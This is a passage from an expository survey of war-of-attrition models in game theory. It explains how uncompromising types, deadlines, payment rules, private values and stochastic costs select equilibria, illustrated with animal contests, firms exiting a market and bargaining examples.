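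Since A can be any positive number, either player can make the initial concession in the limit, with any probability below 1. In the remaining two equilibria, one side is certain to concede at the start. These are the limits when z_1 falls faster or more slowly than √ε. For instance, if z_1 = ε^(1/3), player 2 concedes at the start with probability 1 − ε^(1/3), which goes to 1. The limits therefore include every equilibrium outcome that *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* allows in this game.

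In the next table, z_2 is one in a million and z_1 varies between one in a million and one in a hundred. The results match the six cases listed earlier for the basic game almost exactly.

| How z_1 depends on ε | z_1 when ε is 0.000001 | Initial concession | Chance that player 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.000001 | Player 1, 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5·√ε | 0.0005 | Player 1, 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75·√ε | 0.00075 | Player 1, 0.25 | 0.50 |
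| √ε | 0.001 | Neither | 0.67 |
| 1.414·√ε | 0.0014 | Player 2, 0.50 | 0.83 |
| ε^(1/3) | 0.01 | Player 2, 0.99 | 0.997 |

Each row has exactly one equilibrium, so the uniqueness result holds. But knowing only that both probabilities are below 1 per cent is not enough to predict which player will surrender. Even the difference between 0.0005 and 0.0014 changes which player makes the initial concession.

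The cases in the middle of the table arise only when z_1 shrinks in proportion to √ε. If z_1 = ε^p, player 1 is certain to surrender in the limit when p is above 1/2, and player 2 when p is below 1/2. For general stakes with v_1 below v_2, the dividing line is p = v_1/v_2. Shrinking at the same rate means p = 1, which is always above this line, so the player with less at stake surrenders. The line is far below 1 when the stakes are very unequal, but close to 1 when they are 9 and 10.

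Abreu and Gul state their limit results for probabilities that go to zero at the same rate. They note that Kambe also worked out the case where the probabilities are b_1 and b_2 raised to the same growing power n. If b_1 is 0.5 and b_2 is 0.1, the probabilities at n = 6 are about 0.016 and 0.000001. For the birds, this is equivalent to p = 0.30, and player 2 surrenders. The abstract of Kambe's *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (1994) accordingly lists two sources of bargaining power, patience and a higher chance of being uncompromising.

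Whether it is natural to assume that the two probabilities shrink at the same rate depends on where the uncompromising types come from. If the two birds are drawn at random from one population, and stubbornness is unrelated to how much they value the territory, then z_1 = z_2 however rare stubborn birds are. In that case there is good reason to select the equilibrium in which player 1 surrenders immediately. But a firm and a trade union are not drawn from one population, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect their probabilities to shrink at the same rate.

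### Whether a negligible doubt should decide the outcome

It is uncomfortable that, even with equal rates, a one-in-a-million chance of irrationality should determine who gets the prize. Abreu and Gul raise this objection to their own theory, after raising a similar one to its leading rival, Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining. In that model, two people take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and the only drawback of refusing an offer is the wait for the next one. The model has one equilibrium. When offers come quickly, the wait hardly matters to either person, yet it completely determines the division. If two otherwise identical bargainers take 5 and 10 seconds to make a counter-offer, the faster one gets about two thirds of the pie.

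They reply that a theory of this kind has to rest on some small feature, because it seeks a definite division where many seem possible and the large features of the situation do not determine which one occurs. They favour irrationality as that feature because a slight initial doubt about the opponent's rationality can become very large as the players watch each other, whereas the cost of a short wait does not grow in this way.

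The bird example supports this reply but also shows a limit to it. With z at 0.0001, player 2's reputation rises from that level to certainty if the fight lasts 46 days, passing one half on about day 43. But the probability that a contest lasts that long is about 3 in 100 million, because player 1 nearly always leaves at the start. Large doubt about player 2's type therefore affects behavior almost entirely through player 1's anticipation of a fight that hardly ever happens. For the argument to hold, a rational player 1 must reason correctly about that fight and expect player 2 to reason about it in the same way. The reply also does not settle the relative sizes of z_1 and z_2, which determine which player has to anticipate the fight.

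Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero object to the uncompromising type at any probability, writing that it "abandons a core principle of game theory", the study of rational actors. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a rational player can have good reasons never to concede. Myatt cites Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's model, in which two firms wait for each other to leave a declining industry and some firms never leave because they would make a profit for ever even if the rival stayed.

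Abreu and Gul add that in many settings the chance of meeting an inflexible opponent is not tiny, and that many of their results hold whatever its size. In those cases, the limit is unnecessary. Taking the limit can also be misleading. In the earlier example with starting probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05, player 2 makes the initial concession, but player 1 would surrender if both probabilities shrank to zero in the same proportion.

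## Players who know only their own stakes

So far, each bird has known the territory's value to the other. Now suppose each knows only its own value, v, and both values are drawn independently from a distribution both birds know. F(v), without a subscript, is the probability that a player's value is v or less, and f(v) is the corresponding density. F_i(t) is still the probability that player i has conceded by time t, and each day of waiting still lowers a player's payoff by 1.

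Private values remove the need to randomise. Players who value the prize more can hold out longer, and the opponent's ignorance of v makes the quitting time unpredictable. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 day, there is an equilibrium in which a player of value v quits at

T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v).

A player whose value is 0.5 quits after 0.19 days, and one whose value is 0.9 quits after 1.40 days. The player with the higher value always wins, and a player with value v expects a gain of v²/2 instead of zero. Nalebuff and Riley credit the biologists Bishop and Cannings with discovering this kind of equilibrium in 1978. Nalebuff and Riley then showed that it is one of a continuum of equilibria.

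### A family of equilibria

Let y_i(t) be the value at which player i quits at time t, so that every player i with a lower value has already gone. A player 1 of value y_1 must be indifferent between quitting at t and waiting a moment longer. Player 2 concedes at rate f(y_2) · y_2′ / (1 − F(y_2)), where y_2′ is the speed at which y_2 is rising. Setting the expected gain from waiting equal to its cost, for each player in turn, gives

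y_1 · f(y_2) · y_2′ = 1 − F(y_2)

y_2 · f(y_1) · y_1′ = 1 − F(y_1).

This is the old condition v_1 · λ_2 = 1, except that the value of the player who is about to quit now rises during the contest. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, f is 1 and F(v) is v. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves a rule for which values quit at the same moment:

y_2/(1 − y_2) = K · y_1/(1 − y_1),

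where K can be any positive number. K = 1 gives the symmetric equilibrium. If K = 9, a player 1 of value 0.5 quits at the same time as a player 2 of value 0.9, and so outlasts nine tenths of possible opponents.

| K | Quitting time of a player 1 of value 0.5 (days) | Quitting time of a player 2 of value 0.5 (days) | Chance that player 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.032 | 0.492 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.50 |
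| 9 | 0.492 | 0.032 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.653 | 0.003 | 0.96 |

The two players differ only in their labels, so the model gives no reason to choose one row over another. Nalebuff and Riley point out, however, that the lopsided rows require a visible label of the kind Maynard Smith considered, such as a difference in age, because otherwise neither animal could tell which role to play.

Nalebuff and Riley also found that natural selection would not remove the lopsided equilibria, since any animal that departed from its role would do strictly worse. The exception is when one side always leaves immediately. A mutant on the other side that was willing to stay only a short time would then do just as well as the rest, because its opponent would always leave first. They suggest that lopsided equilibria could explain pecking orders in which low-ranking animals usually give way but occasionally mount a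 serious challenge.

### The missing condition

A pair of differential equations like this one leaves two constants undetermined, so it needs two more conditions. The start of the contest provides at most one, which is that the players cannot both concede at time 0 with positive probability. In the uniform example, even this condition doesn't determine K, because both players' quitting values start at zero whatever K is. Myatt explains that two known starting values don't give a unique solution here because each equation, solved for the rate at which one player's quitting value changes, has the other player's value in the denominator, and that value is zero at the start.

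The end of the contest doesn't determine K either, because both quitting values approach 1 for every K and neither reaches it in finite time. A player who plans to stay an extra hour on day 10 spends that hour only if the opponent is still there. As the probability of that goes to zero, planning to hold out longer adds almost nothing to the expected wait, so the players with the highest values can put off quitting indefinitely.

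Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero describe the multiplicity with a function they call the hazard potential. It is

Λ(v) = ∫ f(x) / (x(1 − F(x))) dx,

taken from some fixed starting value up to v. In any equilibrium, the potentials of two players who quit at the same moment after the start differ by a constant, C. For uniform values Λ(v) is ln(v/(1 − v)) plus a constant, so choosing C is the same as choosing K.

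The effect of C depends on how the potential behaves at the lowest values. If the potential falls to minus infinity there, as it does in the uniform example, the lowest-value players on both sides quit together at the start, and C determines only how aggressive one side is relative to the other. If the potential is finite there, a nonzero C leaves some of one player's low values with no counterpart on the other side, and a player with one of those values concedes immediately.

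Values spread evenly between 1 and 2 days are an example of the finite case. In one equilibrium, player 2 concedes at time 0 if its value is below 1.5, which happens half the time. The lowest values still in the game are then 1 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2. In other equilibria, player 2 concedes at time 0 with probability one tenth or nine tenths. The probability of an initial concession is therefore undetermined, as it was when both stakes were known.

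Nalebuff and Riley had already drawn this distinction in 1985, using the same integral measured from the other end. They also covered players with different distributions, whereas Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero assume a common distribution but allow values with no upper limit.

### Adding a chance that a player never quits

At the end of their paper Nalebuff and Riley imagine that an animal may, with some probability, become enraged and fight to the death. Let each player be uncompromising in this way with the same probability z, and let q = 1 − z. Then F_i(t) = q · F(y_i(t)), and player 1's condition becomes

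y_1 · q · f(y_2) · y_2′ = 1 − q · F(y_2),

with a matching one for player 2. The right-hand side is the probability that player 2 is still in the contest. It used to fall to zero, but now it cannot fall below z.

Because the opponent never concedes with probability z, each extra day a player plans to stay adds at least z days to the expected wait. A player who plans to stay for t days therefore expects to wait at least z · t days. When the prize is worth at most one day of waiting, no rational player plans to stay longer than 1/z days, so any quitting must happen by then.

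It also has to end on the same date for both players, for the same reason as with known stakes. If one player's rational types had all quit before the other's, the other's remaining rational types would quit at that moment, so the first player would have waited for them to do so. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* calls this shared date the common-upper-endpoint condition.

Since higher values quit later, a player 1 of value 1 and a player 2 of value 1 must both quit on the final date. The rule for simultaneous quitting is now

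y_2/(1 − q·y_2) = K · y_1/(1 − q·y_1).

When both values are 1, each fraction equals 1/z, so K must be 1. Without uncompromising types, both fractions are infinite at that point, so every K satisfies the condition.

In the one remaining equilibrium, a player of value v quits at

T(v) = −v − ln(1 − qv)/q.

| Value of the prize, v | Quitting time, z = 0.1 (days) | Quitting time, z = 0.01 (days) | Quitting time in the symmetric equilibrium, z = 0 (days) |
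|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| 0.99 | 1.47 | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 3.65 | Never |

All quitting ends by about day 1.56 when z is 0.1 and by about day 3.65 when z is 0.01. As z goes to zero, the quitting times approach those of the symmetric equilibrium. When the players' values come from different distributions, the shared end date still leaves exactly one equilibrium, although that equilibrium usually favours one player.

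Uniqueness is useful in practice mainly because it allows comparisons. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* models a dispute in which two parties risk a disaster that would leave both with nothing. With a continuum of equilibria, there would be no single probability that one of them backs down in time. In the limit as the chance of an uncompromising type vanishes, that probability is 0.873 if the gain from prevailing is uniformly distributed between zero and the amount a party keeps by conceding. Shifting both distributions towards larger gains, so that F(v) is v² instead of v, lowers it to 0.805. Giving both parties better information about their own stakes, without changing the average, raises it.

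The choice of the symmetric equilibrium depends on giving both players the same z. Myatt assumes this for simplicity and notes that the analysis extends to unequal probabilities. If z_1 and z_2 differ and both are small, the two fractions at the top are close to 1/z_1 and 1/z_2, so K is close to z_1/z_2. Suppose player 1 is always nine times as likely as player 2 to be uncompromising. As both probabilities vanish, the equilibrium approaches the one with K = 9, in which player 1 wins 82 per cent of the time. A suitable ratio gives any row of the earlier table. So with private stakes, as with known ones, a theorist who takes the vanishing limit must justify the ratio of the two probabilities.

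### Players with good reason never to concede

Fudenberg and Tirole's *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (1986) is the source of the firms mentioned earlier, which never leave a declining industry because they would always make a profit. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and the chance that the rival will never leave gives the model a unique equilibrium. Nalebuff and Riley say they got the idea for their enraged animal from an early version of this work.

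In a simple version of such a market, a firm earns 4 a year while both firms are present and 10 a year once it is alone. Its yearly cost is equally likely to be anything between 3 and 9. With probability 1/6 the cost is below 4, and the firm never leaves because it makes money even if its rival stays forever. A firm with a cost of 7 loses 3 a year while it shares the market and would make 3 a year alone. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that profit is worth 30, or ten times its yearly loss.

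There is no date after which firms stop quitting. A firm with a cost of 4.1 loses only 0.1 a year, and its prize is worth 590 years of losses, so it can wait a very long time. Firms with costs closer to 4 wait even longer. But no firm with a cost above 4 can wait for ever, because after long enough its rival is almost certainly one that will never leave. The cost at which each firm quits must therefore fall all the way to 4 over time. The two firms' quitting costs approach 4 together, which supplies the missing condition.

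Li (2023), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, finds the same pattern when people wait for someone else to pay for a public good. Those who value the good at less than their cost of providing it never provide it. Among the others, the waiting time grows without limit as the value falls towards the cost.

Ponsati and Sakovics (1995), in *The War of Attrition with Incomplete Information*, work out the equilibria of a game in which delay shrinks the payoffs instead of adding a running cost, without assuming that quitting times vary smoothly with a player's type. As Myatt describes the model, players differ in how much they get from conceding. An endless stalemate is worth zero, so a player who would get less than zero from conceding does best never to concede. An example is a negotiator for whom the other side's terms are worse than no agreement. Myatt quotes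 their remark that the game has a continuum of equilibria, but that the equilibrium can be unique if some types are required to have this kind of reason to hold out.

According to Li, Fudenberg and Tirole prove uniqueness by ranking the candidate solutions, while Ponsati and Sakovics use a linear approximation to the equations.

Myatt offers a third interpretation, in which a rational player decides to quit but, with a small probability, is unable to. The opponent sees only that the player is still there, so the equations are the same as for an uncompromising type.

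These interpretations are also relevant to Kreps and Wilson's worry that a theorist could choose the small doubt to suit the desired result. In the market example, the chance that a firm never leaves is the share of firms with costs below 4, which an economist could try to estimate. This chance need not be small, and it will generally differ between two firms with different technologies. The justification is weaker for contests in which everyone is certain to lose from a stalemate, because no rational player would stay for ever. The theorist then has to explain the chance by stubbornness or an inability to quit.

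### Charging winners for part of their own bid

In the auction version of the game, the winner normally pays only the loser's bid. Another way to guarantee a minimum cost of holding out is to charge winners for part of their own bid as well. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, consider a rule under which the winner pays a share q of the loser's bid and 1 − q of their own. With q = 0.9, a winner who was prepared to stay two days and whose rival quit after one pays for 1.1 days. They justify this by arguing that a winner is still fighting at full effort when the loser gives up, and so spends slightly more than the loser. They prove that the equilibrium is unique for every q below 1, even if the two players' values come from different distributions between 0 and 1.

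Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero claim that this rule and the uncompromising type are mathematically equivalent when q = 1 − z. Under Amann and Leininger's rule, player 1's condition is

y_1 · f(y_2) · y_2′ = 1 − q · F(y_2).

This condition differs from the one with uncompromising types only in lacking the factor q on the left. Dividing one player's equation by the other's cancels that factor, so the same pairs of values lead the two players to quit at the same time in both games.

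But the factor does not cancel from the quitting times, which are longer under the payment rule by a factor of 1/q. For uniform values and q = 0.9, the last players quit at 1.73 days instead of 1.56. Contests also always end under the payment rule, whereas two uncompromising players fight forever. In their formal proposition, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero claim only that the pairs are the same, which is correct. They later advise that the choice between the two methods has no analytical consequence, but this is true only in the limit as q approaches 1.

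### Values with no upper limit

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero claim in their abstract that both methods give a unique equilibrium if and only if values have an upper limit. The argument in the uniform example used the highest value, 1, to fix K, so K may seem undetermined when values have no upper limit.

The claim is wrong, and they say so in an author note in the appendix. While trying to prove that many equilibria survive when values are unbounded, they found that the argument ruled out all but the symmetric one. They conclude that the abstract, introduction, proposition and conclusion need revising. The preprint's only listed version, dated 13 March 2026, contains both the claim and the correction.

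An example with exponentially distributed values shows why the correction is right. Let the average value be one day, so that F(v) = 1 − e^(−v). Without uncompromising types, a player 1 with value y_1 and a player 2 with value y_2 quit at the same time when y_2 = K · y_1. A player with value v quits at time K·v²/2 as player 1 and at time v²/(2K) as player 2. With K = 4, a player 1 who values the prize at one day quits after two days, while a player 2 with the same value quits after an eighth of a day. Player 1 wins 80 per cent of the time.

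Suppose each player is uncompromising with probability 0.1, and that an equilibrium favouring player 1 still existed. The hazard potential, recalculated with uncompromising types, has a finite total, so a shift in player 1's favour uses up all of player 2's values while some of player 1's remain. For example, suppose every rational player 2, however much they value the prize, quits before a player 1 who values it at 3.

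Player 2 must concede at a rate of at least 1/3 per day to keep types of player 1 with values of 3 or less indifferent when their turn to quit comes. The probability that player 2 is still in the contest therefore falls to 0.1 within 3 · ln(10), or about 6.9 days. After that only uncompromising types of player 2 remain, so the rational types of player 1 with values above 3, about 5 per cent of them, would all quit at once. But a player 2 with a very high value who was about to quit just before that moment would then stay to collect the prize, so the supposed equilibrium fails. The same reasoning excludes any other equilibrium that favours player 2.

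In the symmetric equilibrium that remains, every player who ever quits does so by about day 3.95, or day 12.2 if z is 0.01. Even a player who values the prize at 100 days quits by then, because an opponent who is still present will almost certainly never quit.

Myatt had reached the general result in 2005, in three lemmas. The first shows that, when some players never quit, players with higher values never quit earlier than those with lower values, and both players quit over the same period, apart from a possible initial concession by one of them. The second shows that two players who quit at the same moment have equal amounts of hazard potential left above their values. Above a value v, this remaining potential is at most ln(1/z)/v, so it is finite for any distribution, even one with no highest value. The third lemma states that the equilibrium is essentially unique. Myatt left out the formal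 proofs because he regarded the results as mild modifications of earlier ones, including those of Fudenberg and Tirole.

The market example also has unbounded stakes when they are measured in years of losses, since the figure rises without limit as a firm's cost approaches 4, but its equilibrium is still unique. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero advise applied researchers to choose distributions with an upper limit so that the refinements will work. Their corrected argument makes this restriction unnecessary, so researchers can keep using the exponential and other common unbounded distributions.

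## Deadlines and other changes that select an equilibrium

Like the uncompromising type, Amann and Leininger's payment rule leaves a single equilibrium, and so does a time limit when stakes are private. In 2005, Myatt applied all three changes to contests in which one player looks stronger than the other, and he reached the same conclusions with each. In *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, Myatt (2025) mainly used a deadline and reported that the results also hold with other techniques, so his conclusions do not depend on an uncompromising type.

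### Putting a price on long threats

Each of Myatt's changes makes it expensive to threaten to wait forever, which in the basic game costs nothing if the threat works:

- As with an uncompromising type, a plan to wait forever has an infinite expected cost if the opponent is unable to quit with probability ξ.
- If winners pay a share β of their own bid, planning to stay longer costs more even when the opponent leaves early. Myatt imagines a player who, with probability β, fails to notice that the opponent has gone and keeps fighting until the planned quitting time.
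- If a coin toss awards the prize after T days, nobody can threaten to stay longer than T. Threatening to stay until T is also costly, because the opponent may value the prize enough to do the same.

The effect of a deadline is easiest to see when the stakes are known. Suppose again that the prize is worth 5 to player 1 and 10 to player 2, and that a coin toss on day 20 awards it if neither has quit. Half a chance of the prize is worth 5 to player 2, who therefore prefers to wait for the toss from day 15 onwards. It is worth only 2.5 to player 1, who will not wait five more days for it and so quits by day 15. Player 2 then has no reason to quit shortly before day 15, so player 1 has no reason to wait then either. Repeating this argument for earlier and earlier days shows that player 1 surrenders on day 0.

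This happens with any time limit longer than 2.5 days, whereas uncompromising types produce certain surrender only in the limit as their probability goes to zero. But the deadline does not select a single equilibrium when the known stakes are equal. If both are 10, both players wait for the toss from day 15, with an expected gain of zero. Before day 15 they can concede at the usual steady rates after an initial concession of any size, so there is still a continuum of equilibria. Uncompromising types with equal probabilities do select a single equilibrium in that case.

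With private stakes, the deadline supplies the missing condition even when the players are alike. Myatt assumes that values have no upper limit, so some players always stay for the toss. If the last early exit is on day s, a player is indifferent between quitting then and waiting for the toss when half the prize is worth T − s days of waiting. That value, 2(T − s), is the same for both players, so their quitting values must be equal at the end, as they must when either player may be uncompromising.

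### Perceived strength

Myatt mainly studies players whose values come from different distributions, both of which are common knowledge. One player can then look stronger beforehand but turn out to value the prize less. Myatt compares the players in three ways and derives a result for each. Player 1 looks stronger in all three.

Player 1 has *first-order dominance* if player 1 is more likely than player 2 to have a value above any given level. If both players' values also have a lower limit above zero, only player 2 concedes at the start with positive probability.

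*Hazard-rate dominance* is a stricter condition. The hazard rate of a player's value at v is the probability density at v divided by the probability that the value is at least v. Player 1 dominates if player 1's hazard rate is lower than player 2's at every value. If values also have no upper limit and the perturbation is small enough, player 2 quits sooner than a player 1 with the same positive value.

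Myatt calls player 1 *stochastically stronger* if player 1's highest possible value is greater or, when neither player's value has an upper limit, if player 2's hazard rate exceeds player 1's by at least some fixed amount at all very high values. In the vanishing limit, player 2 then almost always concedes at once, even when player 2's actual value is higher.

A player whose value distribution first-order dominates the opponent's can still win less often than the values suggest. Suppose player 1's value is spread evenly between 1.5 and 2 days and player 2's between 1 and 2. In the limit as the chance of an uncompromising type goes to zero, player 2 leaves at the start if their value is below 1.2, which happens a fifth of the time. After that, a player 1 who values the prize at 1.8 quits at the same moment as a player 2 who values it at only 1.64. Player 2 wins 43 per cent of contests but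 has the higher value in only 25 per cent.

Myatt attributes this to the reputation player 2 gains by not leaving at the start. The two players' highest possible values are equal here, so player 1 has no advantage in the upper tail to outweigh that reputation.

### Why the highest values matter most

Exponential distributions show how a difference in the upper tail leads to immediate surrender. Suppose the average value is 1 day for player 1 and 2/3 of a day for player 2. Their hazard rates are then 1 and 1.5 at every value, and player 1 has the higher value 60 per cent of the time.

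The indifference conditions imply that, in percentage terms, player 2's quitting value rises two thirds as fast as player 1's. With a time limit, both must end at the same number, y*. Working backwards from there, player 2's quitting value falls more slowly, so at every earlier moment it is the higher of the two. A player 1 of value y_1 quits at the same time as a player 2 of value

y_2 = y*^(1/3) · y_1^(2/3).

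If y* is 8, a player 1 with a value of 1 outlasts every player 2 with a value below 2. If y* is 1,000, which requires a time limit of about 600,000 days, the same player 1 outlasts every player 2 with a value below 10. Fewer than one player 2 in a million has a value above 10. As the time limit grows, y* grows and player 2's chance of winning approaches zero.

Myatt's own intuition is that once long threats are costly, they are credible only from a player with a very high value. Very high values are rare for both players, but the higher the value, the rarer it is for player 2 relative to player 1. A player 2 who expects a long fight is therefore much more likely than player 1 to be facing someone prepared for one.

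Surrender is close to immediate only if the perturbation is extremely small. The next table shows Myatt's solution applied to this example. The median value for player 2 is 0.46 days.

| Time limit (days) | Chance that a player 2 of median value wins | Chance that player 2 wins, averaged over all values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 36% |
| 10 | 15% | 24% |
| 100 | 8.5% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 2.7% | 5.8% |

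A median player 2 has the higher value 37 per cent of the time, so even with a ten-day limit that player loses more than half of the contests it would win if the player with the higher value always won. With a limit ten thousand times player 1's average value, player 2 still wins about one contest in seventeen.

Introducing an uncompromising type has a similar effect. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for player 1 and from 0 to 0.8 for player 2, a player 2 with the median value wins 15 per cent of the time when the chance of an uncompromising type is one in a thousand, and 3 per cent when it is one in a million. Myatt concludes that when a perturbation is small but real, the weaker player's exit is "rapid, rather than always instant", and he advises researchers to consider the size of the perturbation in their application.

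### How uncertainty can make a player stronger

The result depends on the upper tail, so a player others know less about can be the stronger one. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the hazard rate at a high value v is close to (v − μ)/σ². A larger σ lowers this rate, so the player with the larger σ is stochastically stronger, and the means matter only when the standard deviations are equal.

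Suppose player 1's value has a mean of 5 days and a standard deviation of 2, while player 2's has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Player 2 has the higher value almost 99 per cent of the time, but still surrenders at once in the limit as the perturbation vanishes.

This example makes the limit hard to accept as a prediction. Player 1 is more likely than player 2 to exceed a given value only when that value is above 15, and either player exceeds 15 less than once in three million draws. The chance of an uncompromising type must be far smaller than that before such rare values can determine the outcome. Player 2 would have the advantage at any probability an economist could hope to measure.

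The theory is more useful when the difference in uncertainty is large and the difference in means is small. In that case, it suggests that players gain from seeming as if they might care enormously about the prize. Myatt also concludes that players have a reason to spend effort on raising how much they appear to value the prize rather than how much they actually value it.

### The exception for identical players

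None of these rankings applies if both values come from the same distribution and the perturbation treats the players alike. The unique equilibrium is then symmetric and involves delay. When both values are exponentially distributed with an average of 1 day, the average length of a contest approaches a quarter of a day as the perturbation vanishes. If one average is even slightly lower, one player surrenders immediately in the limit.

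As with known stakes of 9 and 10, this jump appears only in the limit. Suppose the averages are 1 and 0.9 days and the time limit is 10,000 days. A player 1 with value 1 quits at the same time as a player 2 with value 1.64, so player 2 still often wins. Results for identical players therefore poorly approximate those for slightly different players only if the perturbation is almost nonexistent.

Many applications nevertheless assume identical players to produce delay. Myatt's leading example is Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen's model of governments that put off dealing with rising debt. Two social groups each hold out, hoping the other will accept a larger share of the tax increase. Alesina and Drazen draw both groups' losses from the same distribution, but Myatt thinks real groups usually differ, in which case one should give way much sooner. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*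 also starts from identical parties. Slightly improving one party's information about its own stakes then makes peace more likely, but it can make peace less likely if the parties already differ.

Myatt acknowledges that his result is hard to reconcile with the long contests people observe. He suggests that a player who looks weaker may stay because early fighting could reveal new information that makes the opponent look weaker instead. In his model, players learn only from the fact that the opponent has not yet conceded.

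### Costs that change during the contest

Gieczewski builds a model around a similar hope, but without private information. Two ride-hailing companies in a price war, for instance, can see their market shares, but neither knows how the shares will change. In the model, both players observe a number, θ, that moves at random. When θ rises, fighting hurts player 1 more and player 2 less.

The model has one equilibrium, and neither player randomises in it. Player 1 surrenders when θ rises above an upper threshold, player 2 surrenders when θ falls below a lower one, and both fight while θ is between the two. Each player fights because θ may soon move far enough to make the other surrender.

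Extreme values of θ have some of the same effects as uncompromising types in other models. If θ is low enough, player 1 makes money during the fight and will not leave, so player 2 must leave. If θ is very high, the roles reverse. These extremes limit what each player can believe about the other at less extreme values.

Only one pair of thresholds is an equilibrium. If both moved up by the same amount, the players would be fighting under worse conditions for player 1. Player 1 was only just willing to fight at the old upper threshold, so would rather quit at the new one. If the upper threshold moved up by less than the lower one, the disputed range would be narrower and fighting in it less harmful to player 2, who would then refuse to quit at the new lower threshold.

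In one of Gieczewski's examples, the prize is worth 2 to each player, fighting costs 5 + θ per unit of time for player 1 and 5 − θ for player 2, and θ has no drift. If we measure time in months and the change in θ over a month has a variance of 1, player 1 concedes when θ reaches about 0.31 and player 2 concedes when it reaches about −0.31. A contest that starts at θ = 0 lasts about a tenth of a month on average, and each player expects to gain about 0.51. When the stakes are known and the costs are fixed, at least one rational player always expects to gain nothing, with or without uncompromising types.

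The lengths of the contests also differ. With uncompromising types, many contests end at the first instant, and the number ending at each later moment falls steadily. In Gieczewski's model, almost none end immediately because θ needs time to reach a threshold, so the most common length is above zero. Gieczewski suggests using this difference to tell the models apart in data.

The two models give much more similar results if θ moves very slowly. With equal prizes and no drift in θ, both thresholds approach the point where the players' costs are equal. At any other starting point, the player with the higher cost surrenders at once. Gieczewski notes that this matches the equilibrium that uncompromising types select, as long as the two players' probabilities of being uncompromising go to zero at similar speeds.

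The models differ again when the costs are exactly equal. Both predict delay, but players use up only half the value of the prize when θ changes slowly, while rational players use up all of it when both sides are equally likely to be uncompromising. Even a very slow θ helps the players coordinate, because they can treat its small movements as a running score and agree that whoever falls far enough behind will leave.

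### Market conditions that affect both players alike

Georgiadis and colleagues rule out randomised quitting by using random changes that move both firms' payoffs in the same direction, as changes in the size of a market would. Equilibria with randomised quitting return if payoffs stop varying or if both firms get the same payoff from leaving.

Without randomised equilibria, both firms know in advance which of them will leave first, so neither stays in the hope that the other will go. Similarly, when players are unequal, a small chance of an uncompromising type makes the weaker one surrender immediately. In this model, however, the weaker firm does not always leave first. Pauli Murto had already found, in the model that Georgiadis and colleagues extend, that the firm with less to gain from selling its assets may leave first, even though it seems better placed to hold out.

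In *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022) call the conclusion that no attrition can take place "unwarranted". Georgiadis and colleagues had ruled out equilibria in which firms quit at some rate across a range of market conditions. Décamps and colleagues instead let a firm randomise at one exact level, so it may leave each time the market falls to that level.

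In their example, the firm with the lower liquidation value randomises when the market falls to the level at which it would leave for certain if its rival were never going to leave. The rival leaves for certain only if the market falls further, to a level that makes the first firm indifferent between staying and leaving. Both may therefore stay for a while even though their liquidation values differ. A later version, *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, attributes the delay to a weaker player's hope that market conditions will turn in its favour.

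Random market conditions therefore do not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Décamps and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis adds equilibria rather than removing them. Theorists also cannot always rely on equilibria without randomisation. *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2024) gives an example that has a randomised equilibrium but none without randomisation.

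### Limited resources

Limits on players' resources also reduce the number of equilibria. Suppose everyone knows that player 1 has enough energy for 10 days of display and player 2 has enough for 20. Player 2 will not quit shortly before day 10, so, by the same backward reasoning as with a deadline, player 1 quits on day 0. Player 1 can therefore lose the territory even if it values the territory more than player 2 does.

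Delay returns when players' limits are private. Huangfu, Ghosh and Liu (2023), in *Resource inequality in the war of attrition*, give each player either a large or a small budget that the opponent cannot see, like a union's secret strike fund. Players with large budgets always fight, and those with small budgets sometimes fight until their money runs out, to make the opponent think their budgets are large.

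The player with a large budget plays the role of the uncompromising type here, but is rational and might choose to surrender. This means there can be a second equilibrium in which one player concedes at the first opportunity whatever their budget, because the opponent would take any unexpected resistance as a sign of a small budget. This problem does not arise with an uncompromising type, which always resists, so resistance is never unexpected and Bayesian updating determines what the opponent concludes from it.

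Huangfu and colleagues rule out the second equilibrium by restricting players' beliefs. A player with a large budget gains from resisting whenever one with a small budget would, and in some other cases too, so the opponent should attribute unexpected resistance to a large budget. The opponent would then give up, which makes resisting worthwhile whatever the player's budget, so the second equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium. In the remaining equilibrium, making the budgets more unequal can lengthen or shorten the contest.

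## Bargaining when each side may be fixed on one demand

Two people dividing a sum of money could agree on any split, but their dispute becomes a war of attrition if each insists on a larger share than the other will concede. In the simplest version of Abreu and Gul's model, the players divide a pie of size 1. Player i demands a share α_i, and the two demands add up to more than 1. With probability z_i, player i is uncompromising, which here means always demanding α_i, accepting any offer at least that good and rejecting anything less.

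Suppose for now that a rational player has only two options. Player 1 can keep demanding α_1 or concede, taking 1 − α_2 and leaving player 2 with α_2. Both players would rather have their share sooner. A share x received after t months is worth x · e^(−r_i t) to player i, where r_i is the player's discount rate, which is higher for a less patient player.

### From shares of a pie to stakes and costs

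Player i gets α_i by winning and 1 − α_j by conceding. The prize is the difference, α_1 + α_2 − 1, which is the same for both players. The cost of waiting is the interest lost on the share that player i could have by conceding now, or r_i(1 − α_j) per month. Dividing the prize by this cost gives the stake in the units used for the birds:

v_i = (α_1 + α_2 − 1) / (r_i(1 − α_j)).

Each player's concession rate is still 1 divided by the other's stake, so

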